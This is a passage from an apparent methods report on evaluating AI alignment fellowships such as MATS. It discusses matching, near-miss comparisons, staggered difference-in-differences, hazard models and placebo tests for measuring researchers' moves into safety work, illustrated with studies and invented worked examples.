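Comparing fellows with ML researchers in general rules out few other explanations. Most ML researchers would never apply to an alignment fellowship, so we should expect a large difference between the two groups even if the fellowship had no effect.

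### Matching on recorded characteristics

Matching compares the fellows only with panel members who resemble them. In coarsened exact matching, the analyst divides each characteristic recorded before anyone applied into a few broad bands, because hardly any two people have exactly the same number of years, papers and citations. Years since a first paper might become 0 to 2, 3 to 5, and 6 or more. Each combination of bands is a cell, such as vision researchers with 3 to 5 years' experience and fewer than ten papers. The analyst keeps only the cells that contain both fellows and non-fellows. In those cells, each non-fellow gets a weight equal to the number of fellows in the cell divided by the number of non-fellows.

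A very small version with only field and career stage might look like this:

| Cell | Fellows | Other researchers | Weight of each researcher | Rise in the researchers' safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, early career | 30 | 600 | 0.05 | 3.5 points |
| Vision, early career | 10 | 400 | 0.025 | 1.5 points |
| Theory, senior | 2 | 0 | cell discarded | |
| Vision, senior | 0 | 900 | cell discarded | |

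The 600 language researchers now count as 30 people and the 400 vision researchers as 10, so the matched group's average rise is

(30 × 3.5 + 10 × 1.5) / 40 = 3 points

The estimate covers only 40 of the 42 fellows, because nobody in the panel resembled the two senior theorists. This problem grows quickly when matching on more characteristics. Five characteristics with four bands each make 1,024 cells, and many fellows would have nobody from the panel in theirs. Wider bands keep more fellows in the study but match them with people less like them.

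When matching on institution, it is safer to choose researchers from a different laboratory at a similar university than from the fellows' own laboratories, where returning fellows may influence their colleagues.

A propensity score reduces all the recorded characteristics to one number, the chance that someone with those characteristics is a fellow. With A = 1 for fellows as before, and X for the characteristics, it is

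e(x) = P(A = 1 | X = x)

The analyst first fits a model that estimates each person's probability of becoming a fellow, which is their score, e. Fellows who score higher than every non-fellow in the panel have no comparable counterpart, so the analyst drops them. The analyst can then match each remaining fellow to the non-fellow with the closest score, or keep all the non-fellows and give each a weight of e / (1 − e). For example, among 100 people with a score of 0.2, about 20 are fellows and 80 are not, so each of the 80 gets a weight of 1/4 and together they count as 20 people. Before looking at any outcomes, the analyst checks that the two groups now have similar averages for each characteristic, and revises the model if they don't.

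Discarding most of the panel reduces precision less than one might expect. If outcomes vary equally in both groups, comparing 100 fellows with 100 matched researchers gives a standard error only about 40% larger than comparing them with 10,000, because the small number of fellows limits precision either way.

Both methods assume that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, who gets the treatment is unrelated to what they would have done without it. Statisticians call this unconfoundedness. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, stress that better statistical methods don't make this assumption more likely to hold. Their evidence comes from a job-training programme whose effect a randomised experiment had already measured.

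### What evaluations of job training found

In the 1970s, the US National Supported Work programme trained people with very poor job prospects, including former prisoners and people who had been addicted to drugs. Evaluators randomly assigned about half of the people they studied to a control group. In a 1986 study, the economist Robert LaLonde used this experiment to test other methods. He kept the people who had received training, replaced the control group with people from two national surveys, and checked whether the usual statistical adjustments gave the same answer as the experiment.

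In the experiment, training raised men's yearly earnings by an estimated $886. Before the programme, the men in the two surveys had earned more than four and six times as much as the trainees. An unadjusted comparison of later earnings therefore made training appear to lower a man's earnings by $8,870 a year on one survey and $15,578 on the other. LaLonde then narrowed the surveys to people more like the trainees, which gave him six comparison groups in all. After he adjusted for every recorded characteristic, including earlier earnings, the results ranged from a loss of $1,228 to a gain of $1,466. Simple difference-in-differences did no better, with results from a loss of $1,637 to a gain of $1,714. Tests of how well each model fitted the data did little to help choose among them.

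Thirteen years later, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a much more hopeful conclusion. They used propensity scores on a smaller group of men with two years of earlier earnings data. The experiment showed a gain of $1,794 for these men, and the matched estimates came close to it. Dehejia and Wahba attributed this to discarding survey respondents who were unlike the trainees.

Imbens and Xu repeated the exercise with ten modern methods. Once they had limited the data to people with similar propensity scores, the methods mostly produced similar estimates. With one survey, the estimates centred on the experimental result. With the other, they were all negative, while the corresponding experiment showed a small gain that could have been due to chance. Most estimates were also negative on LaLonde's original, larger sample of men.

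They also estimated the programme's effect on earnings in 1975, before the training began, when the true effect must be zero. Every method found a large loss with both surveys, even the one that had produced the correct estimate for later earnings. The trainees therefore differed from their matches in some way that the remaining characteristics did not capture, and the earlier agreement was partly luck. Without the experiment, nobody could have known which survey produced the correct estimate.

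Matching did even worse at showing who benefited. In the experimental data, the estimated effects for different kinds of men ranged from a loss of $236 to a gain of $3,817. With the better survey, before Imbens and Xu removed people without close counterparts, they ranged from a loss of $5,667 to a gain of $7,102, although the average was about right. Anyone running a matched study of a fellowship should therefore be especially cautious about claiming that the fellowship helps, say, theorists more than vision researchers.

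In the job-training data, unrecorded differences between trainees and their matches usually made the programme look less effective than it was, because the trainees had poorer prospects. In alignment, such differences would make a fellowship look more effective than it is, because fellows are more interested in safety than researchers with similar publication records.

Imbens and Xu found one case that passed the check on earlier outcomes, a study of lottery winners that included six years of earnings from before they won. A long history may capture much of what the other variables miss. A panel can provide that history for established researchers, but a PhD student with four papers on image segmentation has almost no history to match on.

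### Interest that the records miss

Suppose a cell contains 1,000 researchers who are identical in every recorded respect. Fifty of them are strongly interested in safety. Without any help, 40% of those fifty would switch to alignment, compared with only 2% of the other 950. Twenty of the interested researchers get into a fellowship, which raises their chance of switching from 40% to 60%, a true effect of 20 percentage points.

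Among the 980 researchers who didn't attend, 12 of the 30 who were interested switch, as do 19 of the other 950. That is 31 people, or 3.2%, so the matched estimate is about 57 points. This estimate is wrong even though the groups match perfectly on everything the analyst can see. A propensity score doesn't help, because the model gives all 1,000 people the same 2% chance of becoming a fellow, when the real chance was 40% for some and zero for the rest. A larger panel wouldn't help either, since 100,000 researchers in the same proportions would give the same wrong answer with more apparent precision.

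A sign of the interest itself would improve the comparison. Suppose 60% of the interested researchers had cited a safety paper before applications opened, compared with 4% of the others. Among non-fellows with such a citation, 18 are interested and 38 are not, and about 14% of the 56 switch. For fellows who had cited safety papers, the estimate falls from 57 points to 46, which is still more than twice the true effect. If a second sign is as common as the first in each group, and independent of it within each group, about 35% of the non-fellows with both signs switch, and the estimate falls to 25 points. But only about a third of the fellows have both, so the others need a different comparison.

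Several traces are available:

- Earlier applications to alignment programmes are probably the strongest, because applying takes effort. They exist only in the programmes' own files.
- Citations of safety papers cover the whole panel. Papers on RLHF should not count, since many researchers cite them for reasons that have nothing to do with safety.
- Posts on the forums where alignment researchers write can show interest well before a first paper, though many people use pseudonyms or only read.
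- Introductory courses on AI safety show that someone spent weeks on the subject. The course providers hold the records, so using them requires consent.

Having co-authors who had already published on safety is another sign, as the studies of physicists suggested. All of these signs must date from before the application, because matching on anything the fellowship prompted would remove part of its effect from the comparison.

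As when tracing people who stop publishing, the analyst has to search equally hard for information about both groups. Fellows list their courses and forum posts on application forms, which other ML researchers never fill in. If the study takes fellows' courses from these forms and everyone else's from public profiles, it will match fellows who took a course with the few other researchers who listed theirs publicly. Public traces are therefore better for comparing fellows with the wider field, though application forms work well for comparing applicants with one another.

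Even the forms contain weak measures. The analysis of MATS admissions concludes that a checklist of earlier involvement in AI safety probably contributed little to selection, and recommends asking how deep the involvement went. The summer 2026 form also mistakenly swapped the follow-up questions about research programmes and courses, so anyone matching on these answers would have to correct them first.

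Matching on the earlier safety share, by finding outsiders who also had 10% of their papers on safety, can overstate the fellowship's effect. A fellow's one safety paper in ten may be the start of a move into safety, while an outsider's may have been a co-author's idea. If the outsider then goes back to her usual topic, the difference will look like an effect of the fellowship.

### Recruiting people who already follow the subject

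An analyst can also look for untreated people in places where interest is common, such as among a newsletter's subscribers or a course's former students. A study of an effective altruism conference shows what can go wrong. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and AI risk is one of their main concerns. Fodor and Tidmarsh, who were on the organising committee of the movement's 2023 conference in Melbourne, surveyed attendees shortly before the conference and again six months after it. They recruited a comparison group from the movement's Australian mailing list, Facebook groups, personal contacts and people who had been accepted but did not attend.

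The groups differed from the start. Attendees had been to 5.7 of the movement's events in the previous six months, against 3.1 in the comparison group, and had 12.9 friends in the movement, against 4.9. They had also applied much more recently for grants and for jobs at its organisations. But they had donated A$839 over six months, against A$2,430. Fodor and Tidmarsh thought the comparison group probably contained more established professionals and fewer students. They couldn't check, because they had left out questions about age to keep the survey short.

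Difference-in-differences allows for such gaps if they would otherwise have stayed constant, but this assumption failed for donations. Attendees gave $43 more in the second survey than in the first, and the comparison group gave $1,263 less, so the conference appeared to have raised donations by $1,306, a highly statistically significant result. Fodor and Tidmarsh didn't believe it, because some people give once a year before the Australian tax year ends in June, and only the first survey covered June. The comparison group happened to include three large donors of this kind, and without them the apparent effect fell to $341 and was no longer significant. A fellowship study could make the same mistake if its comparison group published mainly at conferences held at different times of year from the fellows' conferences.

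None of the other numerical measures changed significantly more in one group than in the other. These included how important people found the movement's principles, how they ranked causes such as AI risk, and how recently they had applied for jobs in the movement. Fodor and Tidmarsh say they can rule out effects above about 20% on most measures. This is useful evidence against a weekend conference noticeably changing most of the people who attend, but much weaker evidence about career changes. Only 78 people completed the study, after 42% of each group had dropped out, and the attendees among them were about 15% of everyone at the conference. If one attendee in ten made a major career change, the survey would have reached only a handful of them.

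### People admitted later and people who declined

A programme's future fellows pass the same selection as its current ones, so they can serve as the comparison group until they start. Public lists of alumni are enough to identify them. If the 2024 fellows write more safety papers in 2025 than the people who will become fellows in 2026, the difference can't be due to outsiders being generally unwilling to work on alignment.

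The weakness of comparing fellows with future fellows is timing. Someone who applies in 2026 may have become interested in alignment only that year, so she is a poor guide to what a 2024 fellow, who was already interested, would have done without the fellowship. The comparison then overestimates the fellowship's effect. Studies of job training face a similar problem called the Ashenfelter dip, a temporary fall in earnings that often comes just before people enrol. With fellowships, interest probably peaks just before people apply. The group of future fellows also tends to leave out people who found a safety job in 2025, since they had no need to apply in 2026. The best version of this comparison uses people who won a place at the same time as the fellows but deferred it, though there are seldom many.

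People who decline an offer passed the same selection process as the fellows, at the same time, but their reasons for declining can bias the comparison. Someone who turns down a fellowship for a job on a safety team is ahead of most fellows, so including her makes the programme look less effective. Including someone who has lost interest, or who has a much better paid offer from a company working on something else, makes it look more effective. The two biases may cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to.

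Programmes could easily ask people why they decline and record the answers. Those who withdrew because of a visa refusal or a family illness would be an excellent comparison group. Pooling them across several programmes and years might make the group large enough.

### Near-miss applicants

Rejected applicants wanted the same fellowship at the same time as accepted ones, and the same people judged them. Using them as the comparison group removes much of the difference in inclination that matching can't remove. Some difference remains if the programme prefers more committed applicants, as MATS does. Limiting the group to applicants who only just missed a place reduces it further.

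The best-known precedent in science is a programme that let young doctors fulfil their military obligations during the Vietnam War by doing research at the US National Institutes of Health. Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness (2021), in *Long-term effects from early exposure to research*, followed about 3,000 medical graduates who had applied between 1965 and 1975. The study compared participants with applicants who had passed a first screening but weren't selected, and used recorded characteristics to make the two groups more alike. Participants were about twice as likely to take a research-focused job after their training, and they went on to publish more and win more grants.

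This combines two of the methods above, since Azoulay and colleagues first restricted the comparison to serious applicants and then adjusted for what they knew about them. An alignment study should do the same. But their result probably doesn't apply to alignment fellowships. Many of the doctors applied at least partly to avoid being sent to war, so applying was weaker evidence of interest in research than applying to an alignment fellowship is of interest in alignment. Those whom the NIH rejected may also have had to do their military service elsewhere, which would have kept them away from research for a time, whereas a rejected MATS applicant can start an alignment project immediately. The NIH programme also lasted years instead of weeks. These differences would all make its effect larger than that of a summer fellowship.

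The number of near-misses a programme has depends on how close to acceptance an applicant must come to count as one. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* covers MATS's summer 2026 round, which MATS calls 10.0. Its website is unsigned but uses MATS's internal application records and recommends changes to the next round, so it very probably comes from MATS or someone working for MATS.

| Outcome in the summer 2026 round | Applicants |
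|---|---|
| Offered a place | 126 |
| Ranked by a mentor and put on the waiting list | 63 |
| Invited to a test or interview but not ranked | 330 |
| Reached the last stage but got no invitation | 285 |
| Rejected before the last stage | 1,399 |

The 63 people on the waiting list are the most similar to the fellows, but there are only half as many of them, and a few may have become fellows when others declined. Adding the 330 who were tested or interviewed makes the comparison group much larger but less similar to the fellows. An analyst could report both results. If the estimated effect rises sharply when the 330 are added, the probable reason is that they include weaker or less committed applicants.

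This round also has no single cut-off. Each mentor ranked their own applicants, so someone who came fifth with a popular mentor may have been stronger than someone who came first with another. It makes more sense to compare each fellow with the next person on the same mentor's list. The two will usually have similar research interests too, because they applied for the same projects.

Rejection can change what people do. An applicant who would have kept working on alignment if the fellowship had never existed may take rejection as proof that she isn't good enough and go back to image segmentation. That makes the programme look more effective than it is. Someone who came close may instead try harder, which makes it look less effective. Comparing applicants' stated plans with what they did after a rejection would give some idea of how common each reaction is.

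### Near-misses who apply again

Of the roughly 2,200 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026, 569 had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* Mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-timers, so returning applicants made up nearly half of everyone ranked (86 of 188). Many MATS fellows were therefore once rejected applicants, and someone in the comparison group one year may well be a fellow the next.

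Among applicants in experimental research who reached the last stage, mentors ranked 25.9% of the returning applicants and 14.6% of the first-timers, although the two groups had almost the same average application score (2.51 and 2.44, respectively). These figures seem to conflict with the analysis's conclusion that returning applicants mostly gain at the earlier stages and that mentors don't see them very differently from first-timers. Perhaps mentors valued something the score doesn't measure, such as the returning applicants' persistence or relevant work they had done since their last attempt.

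These figures don't show what share of rejected applicants try again, because the form had no questions about which earlier round people had applied to or how far they had got. A panel could measure that share by linking the records of successive rounds, and it should also match on the number of earlier attempts.

How the analyst handles reapplicants can change the estimate considerably. Suppose a fellowship raises everyone's chance of switching by 18 points, and 60% of the original fellows switch. Of 100 near-misses, the 20 keenest get in the following year. Without the fellowship, 70% of those 20 and 35% of the other 80 would have switched, or 42% overall.

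If the analyst drops the 20, the comparison is between 60% and 35%, and the estimate of 25 points is too high. If the 20 stay in the comparison group, their own fellowship raises their rate to 88% and the group's to about 46%, so the estimate of 14.4 points is too low. This lower figure is still useful because it measures what an offer this year is worth to someone who can try again. The analyst can get the effect of attending by dividing the lower figure by the difference in attendance. All of the fellows attended and 20% of the near-misses eventually did, so 14.4 / 0.8 gives the correct 18 points. This works here because the fellowship helps people equally whether they get in at the first or the second attempt.

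### Near-misses who join other programmes

Someone who narrowly misses a place at MATS is a strong candidate for other fellowships. In the example at the start of this section, the near-misses' safety share rose by 33 points. Suppose a quarter of them joined another programme and gained 51 points, while the rest gained 27. The fellows gained 50 points, so the estimated effect is 17 points if they are compared with all the near-misses, but 23 if they are compared only with those who joined no other programme.

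The 23 points are probably too high as an estimate of what the fellowship does compared with no programme at all. The near-misses who found another place were probably the more determined ones, and might have gained more than 27 points without that place. Leaving them out makes the comparison group less like the fellows. The 17 points compare the fellowship with whatever else was open to its applicants, including rival programmes. That suits a decision about one fellowship among many, but 17 points is too low as an estimate of what alignment fellowships achieve as a whole.

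### The strongest fellows

Applicants who narrowly missed a fellowship resemble the fellows who only just got in, but are a much weaker comparison for those whom every mentor wanted. Some people who run fellowships think most of the value comes from two or three exceptional participants in each group, and that the rest are admitted partly because nobody can identify the exceptional ones in advance. If so, researchers who compare applicants just above and below the cut-off could find a small effect and miss most of what the programme achieves.

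The strongest applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help. If a fellowship raises their chance of entering from 90% to 95%, and that of borderline applicants from 40% to 60%, its effect on entry is four times as large for the borderline group. It could still benefit the strongest fellows more in other ways, for instance if they meet a co-founder and start an organisation. Comparing fellows with near-misses shows the effect near the cut-off, so it can help a funder decide whether a programme should take 140 people instead of 120, but it is a poor guide to what would be lost if the programme closed.

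To learn about the strongest fellows, a study needs equally strong applicants who missed out for reasons unrelated to their ability. MATS lets mentors choose their fellows, which may provide a few. Some mentors have far more good applicants than places, so two people with the same application score can have very different chances depending on whom they applied to work with. Three mentors also dropped out before or during the summer 2026 programme, so anyone who had applied mainly to them lost a chance, whatever their ability. The best of these applicants may have found another mentor, so this group would probably be somewhat weaker than the strongest fellows, but it would come closer to them than the waiting list.

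## Estimating the effect and checking it

The right model for estimating the fellowship's effect from a panel with a comparison group depends on the outcome. The number of safety papers a researcher publishes can rise or fall from year to year, so a regression with person and year effects suits it well. A switch into alignment happens at most once, so it calls for a hazard model.

### A coefficient for each year

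The regression extends difference-in-differences to many years:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + Σ βₖDₖᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Yᵢₜ is the number of safety papers person i publishes in year t. The person effect, αᵢ, accounts for steady differences between people. The year effect, λₜ, accounts for whatever changes everyone's output in a given year, such as the growth of the field. Dₖᵢₜ is 1 if year t is k years from the start of person i's fellowship and 0 otherwise, so it is always 0 for people who never attend. Σ adds up the terms for every k except −1, and εᵢₜ is what the rest of the equation doesn't explain.

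The coefficients βₖ are the quantities of interest. The year before the fellowship is the baseline for all of them because k = −1 is left out. If β₂ is 0.4, fellows' yearly output rose by 0.4 papers more than the comparison group's between the baseline year and the second year after the fellowship began. The coefficients for earlier years, such as β₋₃, should be close to zero if the two groups' output followed parallel trends before the fellowship. Plotting all the coefficients shows whether an effect grows or fades over time, which a single before-and-after comparison can't show.

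With only two periods, the person effect drops out and the model reduces to a comparison of changes, as in Jurgens's panel for *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences*. Jurgens clustered his standard errors by author. A fellowship study also needs to cluster by person, since several observations of the same person carry less information than the same number from different people.

### Fellows who start in different years

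Many studies replace the separate βₖ with a single coefficient for all the years after treatment. Economists call this regression two-way fixed effects, because it gives each person and each year its own constant. It works when everyone starts treatment at the same time, but can give badly wrong estimates when they don't.

Here are invented figures for two equally large cohorts:

| Safety papers per person | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
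|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows who start in 2023 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Fellows who start in 2024 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Without a fellowship, everyone's output would have risen by 0.1 papers a year. The fellowship adds 0.2 papers in the year it begins and 0.8 in the next, because research takes time to publish. The average effect is 0.4 papers a year over the early cohort's two years and the late cohort's one.

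The regression's single coefficient turns out to be the average of two comparisons. In 2023, the early fellows gained 0.3 papers and the late fellows, who hadn't started, gained 0.1. The difference is 0.2, which is correct. In 2024, the late fellows gained 0.3 and the early fellows gained 0.7, a difference of −0.4. The estimate is therefore

½ × 0.2 + ½ × (−0.4) = −0.1

The fellowship helped everyone in every year, but the regression makes it look harmful because the 2024 comparison uses the early fellows as a control group while their own fellowship is still raising their output. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2023) calls comparisons with people who are already treated "forbidden".

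Adding people who never attend reduces the error but doesn't remove it. If this third group is as large as each cohort, the estimate rises to 0.2, because the regression then gives no weight to the early cohort's second year. If it is very large, the estimate rises to about 0.35. The error therefore matters most in a study of near-misses, where the comparison group is small.

The remedy in Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, is to estimate each cohort's effect in each year separately and average afterwards. For people who start in year g, the effect in year t is

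ATT(g, t) = E(Yₜ − Yg₋₁ | start in g) − E(Yₜ − Yg₋₁ | comparison group)

ATT is the average effect on the treated, and Yg₋₁ is the outcome in the year before the cohort starts. The comparison group contains only people who never attend, or those who haven't started by year t. In the example, suppose near-misses who never attend a programme go from 0.15 papers to 0.25 and then 0.35. The method correctly estimates the early cohort's effect in 2024 as (1.2 − 0.2) − (0.35 − 0.15) = 0.8, and the late cohort's as (0.5 − 0.2) − (0.35 − 0.25) = 0.2. The analyst can then average the effects by years since the fellowship, by cohort or by calendar year.

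Including people who haven't started yet makes the comparison group larger, but only until they start. In the example, everyone in the two cohorts has started by 2024, so estimating any effect for that year requires the near-misses. Callaway and Sant'Anna favour people who never take part when there are enough of them and they resemble those who do. This is a trade-off for fellowships, because near-misses who never get in anywhere are a less determined group than those who succeed a year later.

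Giving each year its own βₖ doesn't solve the problem either, if the fellowship's effect differs between cohorts. *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Abraham and Sun, 2018) shows that each coefficient can pick up effects from other years. This includes the coefficients for years before treatment, so the regression may show an earlier trend that never existed. The paper is an early draft of a method now usually cited as Sun and Abraham. In its data on 2,813 older Americans who had been in hospital, the usual regression gave estimates implying that going into hospital lowers people's own medical spending and raises their earnings. The corrected estimates had the opposite signs.

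Abraham and Sun's correction estimates separate yearly coefficients for each cohort, then averages them, weighted by cohort size. *An Anatomy of Event Studies* (2024) explains that each coefficient compares one cohort's average change with that of people who never receive the treatment. Without other variables in the model, this is very close to Callaway and Sant'Anna's approach. Their method also works when trends are parallel only among people with similar recorded characteristics, so it is the better choice when fellows and near-misses differ in career stage or field. Free software does the calculation, and its guide, CRAN's *Introduction to DiD with Multiple Time*, explains which comparisons are safe.

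Fellowship effects probably differ between cohorts. Someone who finished a fellowship in 2022 entered a much smaller field, with fewer employers and less competition for each job, than someone who finishes in 2026.

### Interest that rises before the application

Trainees' earnings often fall just before they enter job training, a pattern called the Ashenfelter dip. A study that uses that year as its baseline overestimates the effect of training, because it counts a recovery that would have happened anyway. With fellowships, the baseline year is more likely to include a rise in safety publications, because future fellows may start publishing on safety before they apply.

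In another invented example, fellows apply in late 2023 for a programme in summer 2024. On average, they each publish 0.1 safety papers in 2022, 0.3 in 2023 and 0.9 in 2025. ML researchers who never applied publish 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 in the same years. With 2023 as the baseline, the estimated effect is (0.9 − 0.3) − (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.4 papers a year. With 2022 as the baseline, it is 0.6. Which estimate is closer to the truth depends on why the fellows' output rose in 2023.

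| Reason for the rise in 2023 | Fellows' output in 2025 without the programme | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| They wrote safety papers to win a place | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Their interest had risen to a new, steady level | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Their interest would have kept rising at the same rate | 0.9 | 0 |

Only the top row breaks the no-anticipation condition. In *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2025), Baker, Callaway and colleagues date a treatment from its announcement if people react to the announcement. Callaway and Sant'Anna's formula can do this by moving the baseline back from g − 1 to g − δ − 1, where δ is the number of years by which people anticipate the treatment. For a 2024 fellowship with one year of anticipation, the baseline becomes 2022. The comparison group also has to exclude the following year's fellows, who may already be writing papers for their own applications.

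If interest was rising anyway, an earlier baseline makes the estimate worse, because it counts the earlier rise as part of the fellowship's effect. This is probably the more common case. A paper usually appears months after its author began it, so most safety papers from the year of application must reflect an interest that predates the application. No baseline can correct for a trend that would have continued. In the bottom row of the table, even the later baseline gives an estimated effect of 0.4 papers, when the fellowship added none.

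Near-misses are a useful comparison group because they had the same reasons as successful applicants to write about safety before applying. If the near-misses' output went from 0.1 to 0.3 and then to 0.7, the estimate is 0.2 with either baseline. A near-miss study should use the last full year before applications opened as its main baseline and a later one as a check. If the two baselines give clearly different estimates, the groups were already diverging before anyone received a decision. Comparisons with people who never applied should report the estimates from both baselines and show the yearly coefficients, because neither estimate is reliable on its own.

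### The yearly chance of switching

For a switch, the analyst can model what happens each year to people who have neither switched nor left research. Let s be the chance that person i switches in year t, q the chance that she leaves research, and 1 − s − q the chance that she carries on as before. Two equations describe them:

log(s / (1 − s − q)) = aₜ + b·Xᵢ + θAᵢ

log(q / (1 − s − q)) = cₜ + d·Xᵢ + φAᵢ

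t is the number of years since the programme's decision, and aₜ and cₜ let the chances of switching and leaving vary from year to year. Xᵢ contains characteristics recorded before the application, such as career stage, field and year of application, and b and d are their weights. Aᵢ is 1 for fellows and 0 for the comparison group. θ is the fellowship's effect on switching, and φ is its effect on leaving. If θ is 0.7, the fellowship roughly doubles the odds of switching rather than carrying on as before, because e⁰·⁷ is about 2.

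Leaving needs its own equation because someone who has left research can no longer switch. Take two groups with the same 10% yearly chance of switching. In one, 5% leave each year, and in the other, 20% do. After five years, 37% of the first group have switched but only 28% of the second. A model that ignored leavers, as if they had merely dropped out of sight, would put both at 41%. So a fellowship that does nothing except keep people in research can still increase the number who eventually switch. The study should report the share who have switched by a fixed date as well as θ. That share is the sum over years of

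(chance of having neither switched nor left by then) × (chance of switching that year)

A job on a safety team counts as a switch under the rule recommended earlier. If enough researchers move to companies to do other work, a third equation can estimate those moves separately from leaving research altogether.

The yearly chances of switching can also mislead when a fellowship mainly makes people switch sooner. If the keenest fellows switch in the first two years, the fellows who haven't switched will be less keen than the remaining near-misses. They may then be less likely to switch in the fourth year, even though the programme discouraged nobody. The share who have switched by each date doesn't have this problem.

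Follow-up of both groups has to start at the admission decision. If it started when each fellow arrived, months later, the fellows would by definition include nobody who gave up research in between, while the near-misses would include several.

*Causal Duration Analysis with Diff-in-Diff* (2024) shows that parallel trends generally fail for an outcome that people enter and never leave, which rules out ordinary difference-in-differences on the share of people who have switched. If one group's hazard, its yearly chance of switching among those who haven't yet, is always 20% and another's is always 10%, the gap between the shares who have switched is 10 points after one year, 17 after two and 22 after three. The gap widens even though both hazards stay constant. The paper suggests assuming instead that the groups' hazards would have moved together without the intervention. That can work when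 a public event affects one group of researchers more than another, because the panel shows how often each group switched beforehand. But if a fellowship study admits only people who haven't switched, neither group has an earlier rate of switching, so a hazard model of the fellowship depends entirely on how good its comparison group is.

The regression makes better use of the data for established researchers with several years of papers, and it also counts professors who add a safety project without switching fields. Most fellowship applicants have few papers or none, so the hazard model will usually be the main analysis for them.

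### A worked case: AI researchers who moved to industry

Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, used models related to both of these to study why AI researchers leave universities for companies and what happens to their citations. The paper's data stop in 2020, so it is now more useful as an example of method than for its figures.

Jurowetzki and colleagues collected 786,118 AI papers published since 2000 and assigned each researcher, for each year, to the institution listed on most of their papers that year. Of the 60,701 people in the final sample, 4,751 (8%) moved from a university to a company.

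To see who moved, they fitted a Cox model, a hazard model that estimates how much each characteristic multiplies the hazard without assuming how the hazard changes over time. Publishing on deep learning had a coefficient of 0.568, which means a 76% higher yearly chance of moving. After they added citations, number of papers and co-author networks, the coefficient fell to 0.177, or a 19% higher chance. Much of the apparent effect of deep learning therefore seems to reflect other differences between those who worked on it and those who didn't. A fellowship's coefficient could shrink in the same way when the analyst adds signs of earlier interest in safety.

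The coefficient for seniority was about −13. Taken literally, this would mean that each extra year since a first paper almost eliminates the chance of moving. This probably happened because the model already measures time in career years, which leaves almost no separate variation in seniority to measure. Converting every coefficient into a percentage is a quick way to catch such problems.

The model does not treat leaving research as a competing outcome. Jurowetzki and colleagues dropped anyone whose papers spanned less than five years or stopped before 2015. This rule removes many false careers created by errors in the database, but it also removes people who joined a company early and stopped publishing.

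To estimate the effect on citations, they matched each person who moved with a similar person who stayed in academia. Those who stayed had no moving date, so they gave each one an artificial date at the same point in their career as their match's move. After these dates, those who moved rose 5 percentile points more in the yearly citation ranking than those who stayed. When the model allowed the effect to change over time, it started at 8 points and shrank by 0.7 points a year, a rate at which it would disappear after a little over eleven years.

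Near-misses don't need an artificial date, because the programme's decision gives them a real one. Two other features of the study would be risky to copy. First, it has no coefficients for the years before the move, so it can't show whether citations were already rising. Jurowetzki and colleagues themselves suggest that companies may have been picking out rising stars. Second, the description of the matching doesn't limit average papers and citations to the years before the move. If those averages cover whole careers, the study partly matched people on the outcome it was trying to explain. Callaway and Sant'Anna rule out using anything recorded after treatment for this reason.

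### Mentors, co-authors and colleagues

All of these models assume no interference between people. Mentors as well as fellows can violate this assumption. For instance, a mentor might informally take on an applicant the programme narrowly rejected. She would then be in the comparison group despite having received much of the treatment.

A panel can measure some of this influence by following people who had written papers with an applicant before the decision. Suppose 12% of the fellows' earlier co-authors switch within three years, compared with 8% of the near-misses'. If 100 fellows have five such co-authors each, the fellowship has brought in about 20 extra people, whom a study of applicants alone would miss.

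The list of co-authors has to be drawn from papers written before the fellowship decision. People who write with a fellow afterwards may do so because they have already become interested in alignment, and counting them as people the fellow brought into the field would reverse cause and effect. It is also better to leave out co-authors who applied for the fellowship too.

Sharing a mentor can also make fellows' outcomes correlated. Four fellows with the same mentor may all join her team, or all leave the field when her project fails, so the analyst learns less from their outcomes than from those of four unconnected people. Roth and colleagues recommend clustering standard errors at the level at which treatment is independently assigned. Since MATS mentors choose from their own lists of applicants, each cluster would be a mentor's fellows and the near-misses from the same list. With only a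 handful of mentors, the usual formulas for clustered errors become unreliable, so the study needs methods designed for few clusters.

### Placebo tests

A placebo test applies the same analysis to a case where the true effect must be zero. Researchers usually do this by pretending that the fellowship began two years earlier than it did, much as Imbens and Xu tested their methods on earnings from before the training.

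A sharper test compares the papers that applicants had already submitted when the programme made its decision. The fellowship can't have influenced the topics of these papers, even if they came out months later. If 15% of the fellows' submitted papers are about safety and only 8% of the near-misses' are, the fellows were already more involved in safety research. OpenReview and arXiv record submission dates, so this test takes little work.

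Another test leaves out the fellows and compares near-misses with applicants who fell somewhat further short. Neither group attended, so if the near-misses switch much more often, the qualities that mentors look for also predict switching. Those qualities would then probably account for some of the gap between fellows and near-misses.

Passing these tests is weaker evidence than it seems. Roth and colleagues point out that the tests often have little chance of detecting an earlier trend. If the gap between fellows and near-misses was widening by 0.1 papers a year, with a standard error of 0.08, the trend would not be statistically significant. Over three years, though, it could add 0.3 papers to the gap that the fellowship didn't cause. Reporting only the results that pass adds further bias, because some studies pass by luck.

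### How wrong the assumptions could be

No test can establish parallel trends, so it is more useful to ask how far the trends could diverge before the conclusion changes. Roth and colleagues describe methods that use the divergence before treatment to gauge how far the trends might have diverged afterwards even without the treatment.

Suppose the gap between fellows and near-misses never changed by more than 0.05 papers from one year to the next before they applied, and the estimated effect two years after the baseline is 0.3 papers. If the gap would have kept changing by at most 0.05 a year without the fellowship, it could have moved by up to 0.1 over those two years, so the true effect lies between 0.2 and 0.4, before allowing for chance. If it could have changed three times as fast, the range is 0 to 0.6. Researchers can therefore claim a positive effect only if the gap would have changed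 at less than three times its earlier maximum rate. That is a fairly modest margin for alignment, because people tend to apply just when their interest is growing fastest.

A similar calculation works for inclination. If some applicants are strongly inclined towards safety work and the rest aren't, the error in a simple comparison of switching rates is

error = (share inclined among fellows − share inclined in the comparison group) × (extra chance of switching among inclined people)

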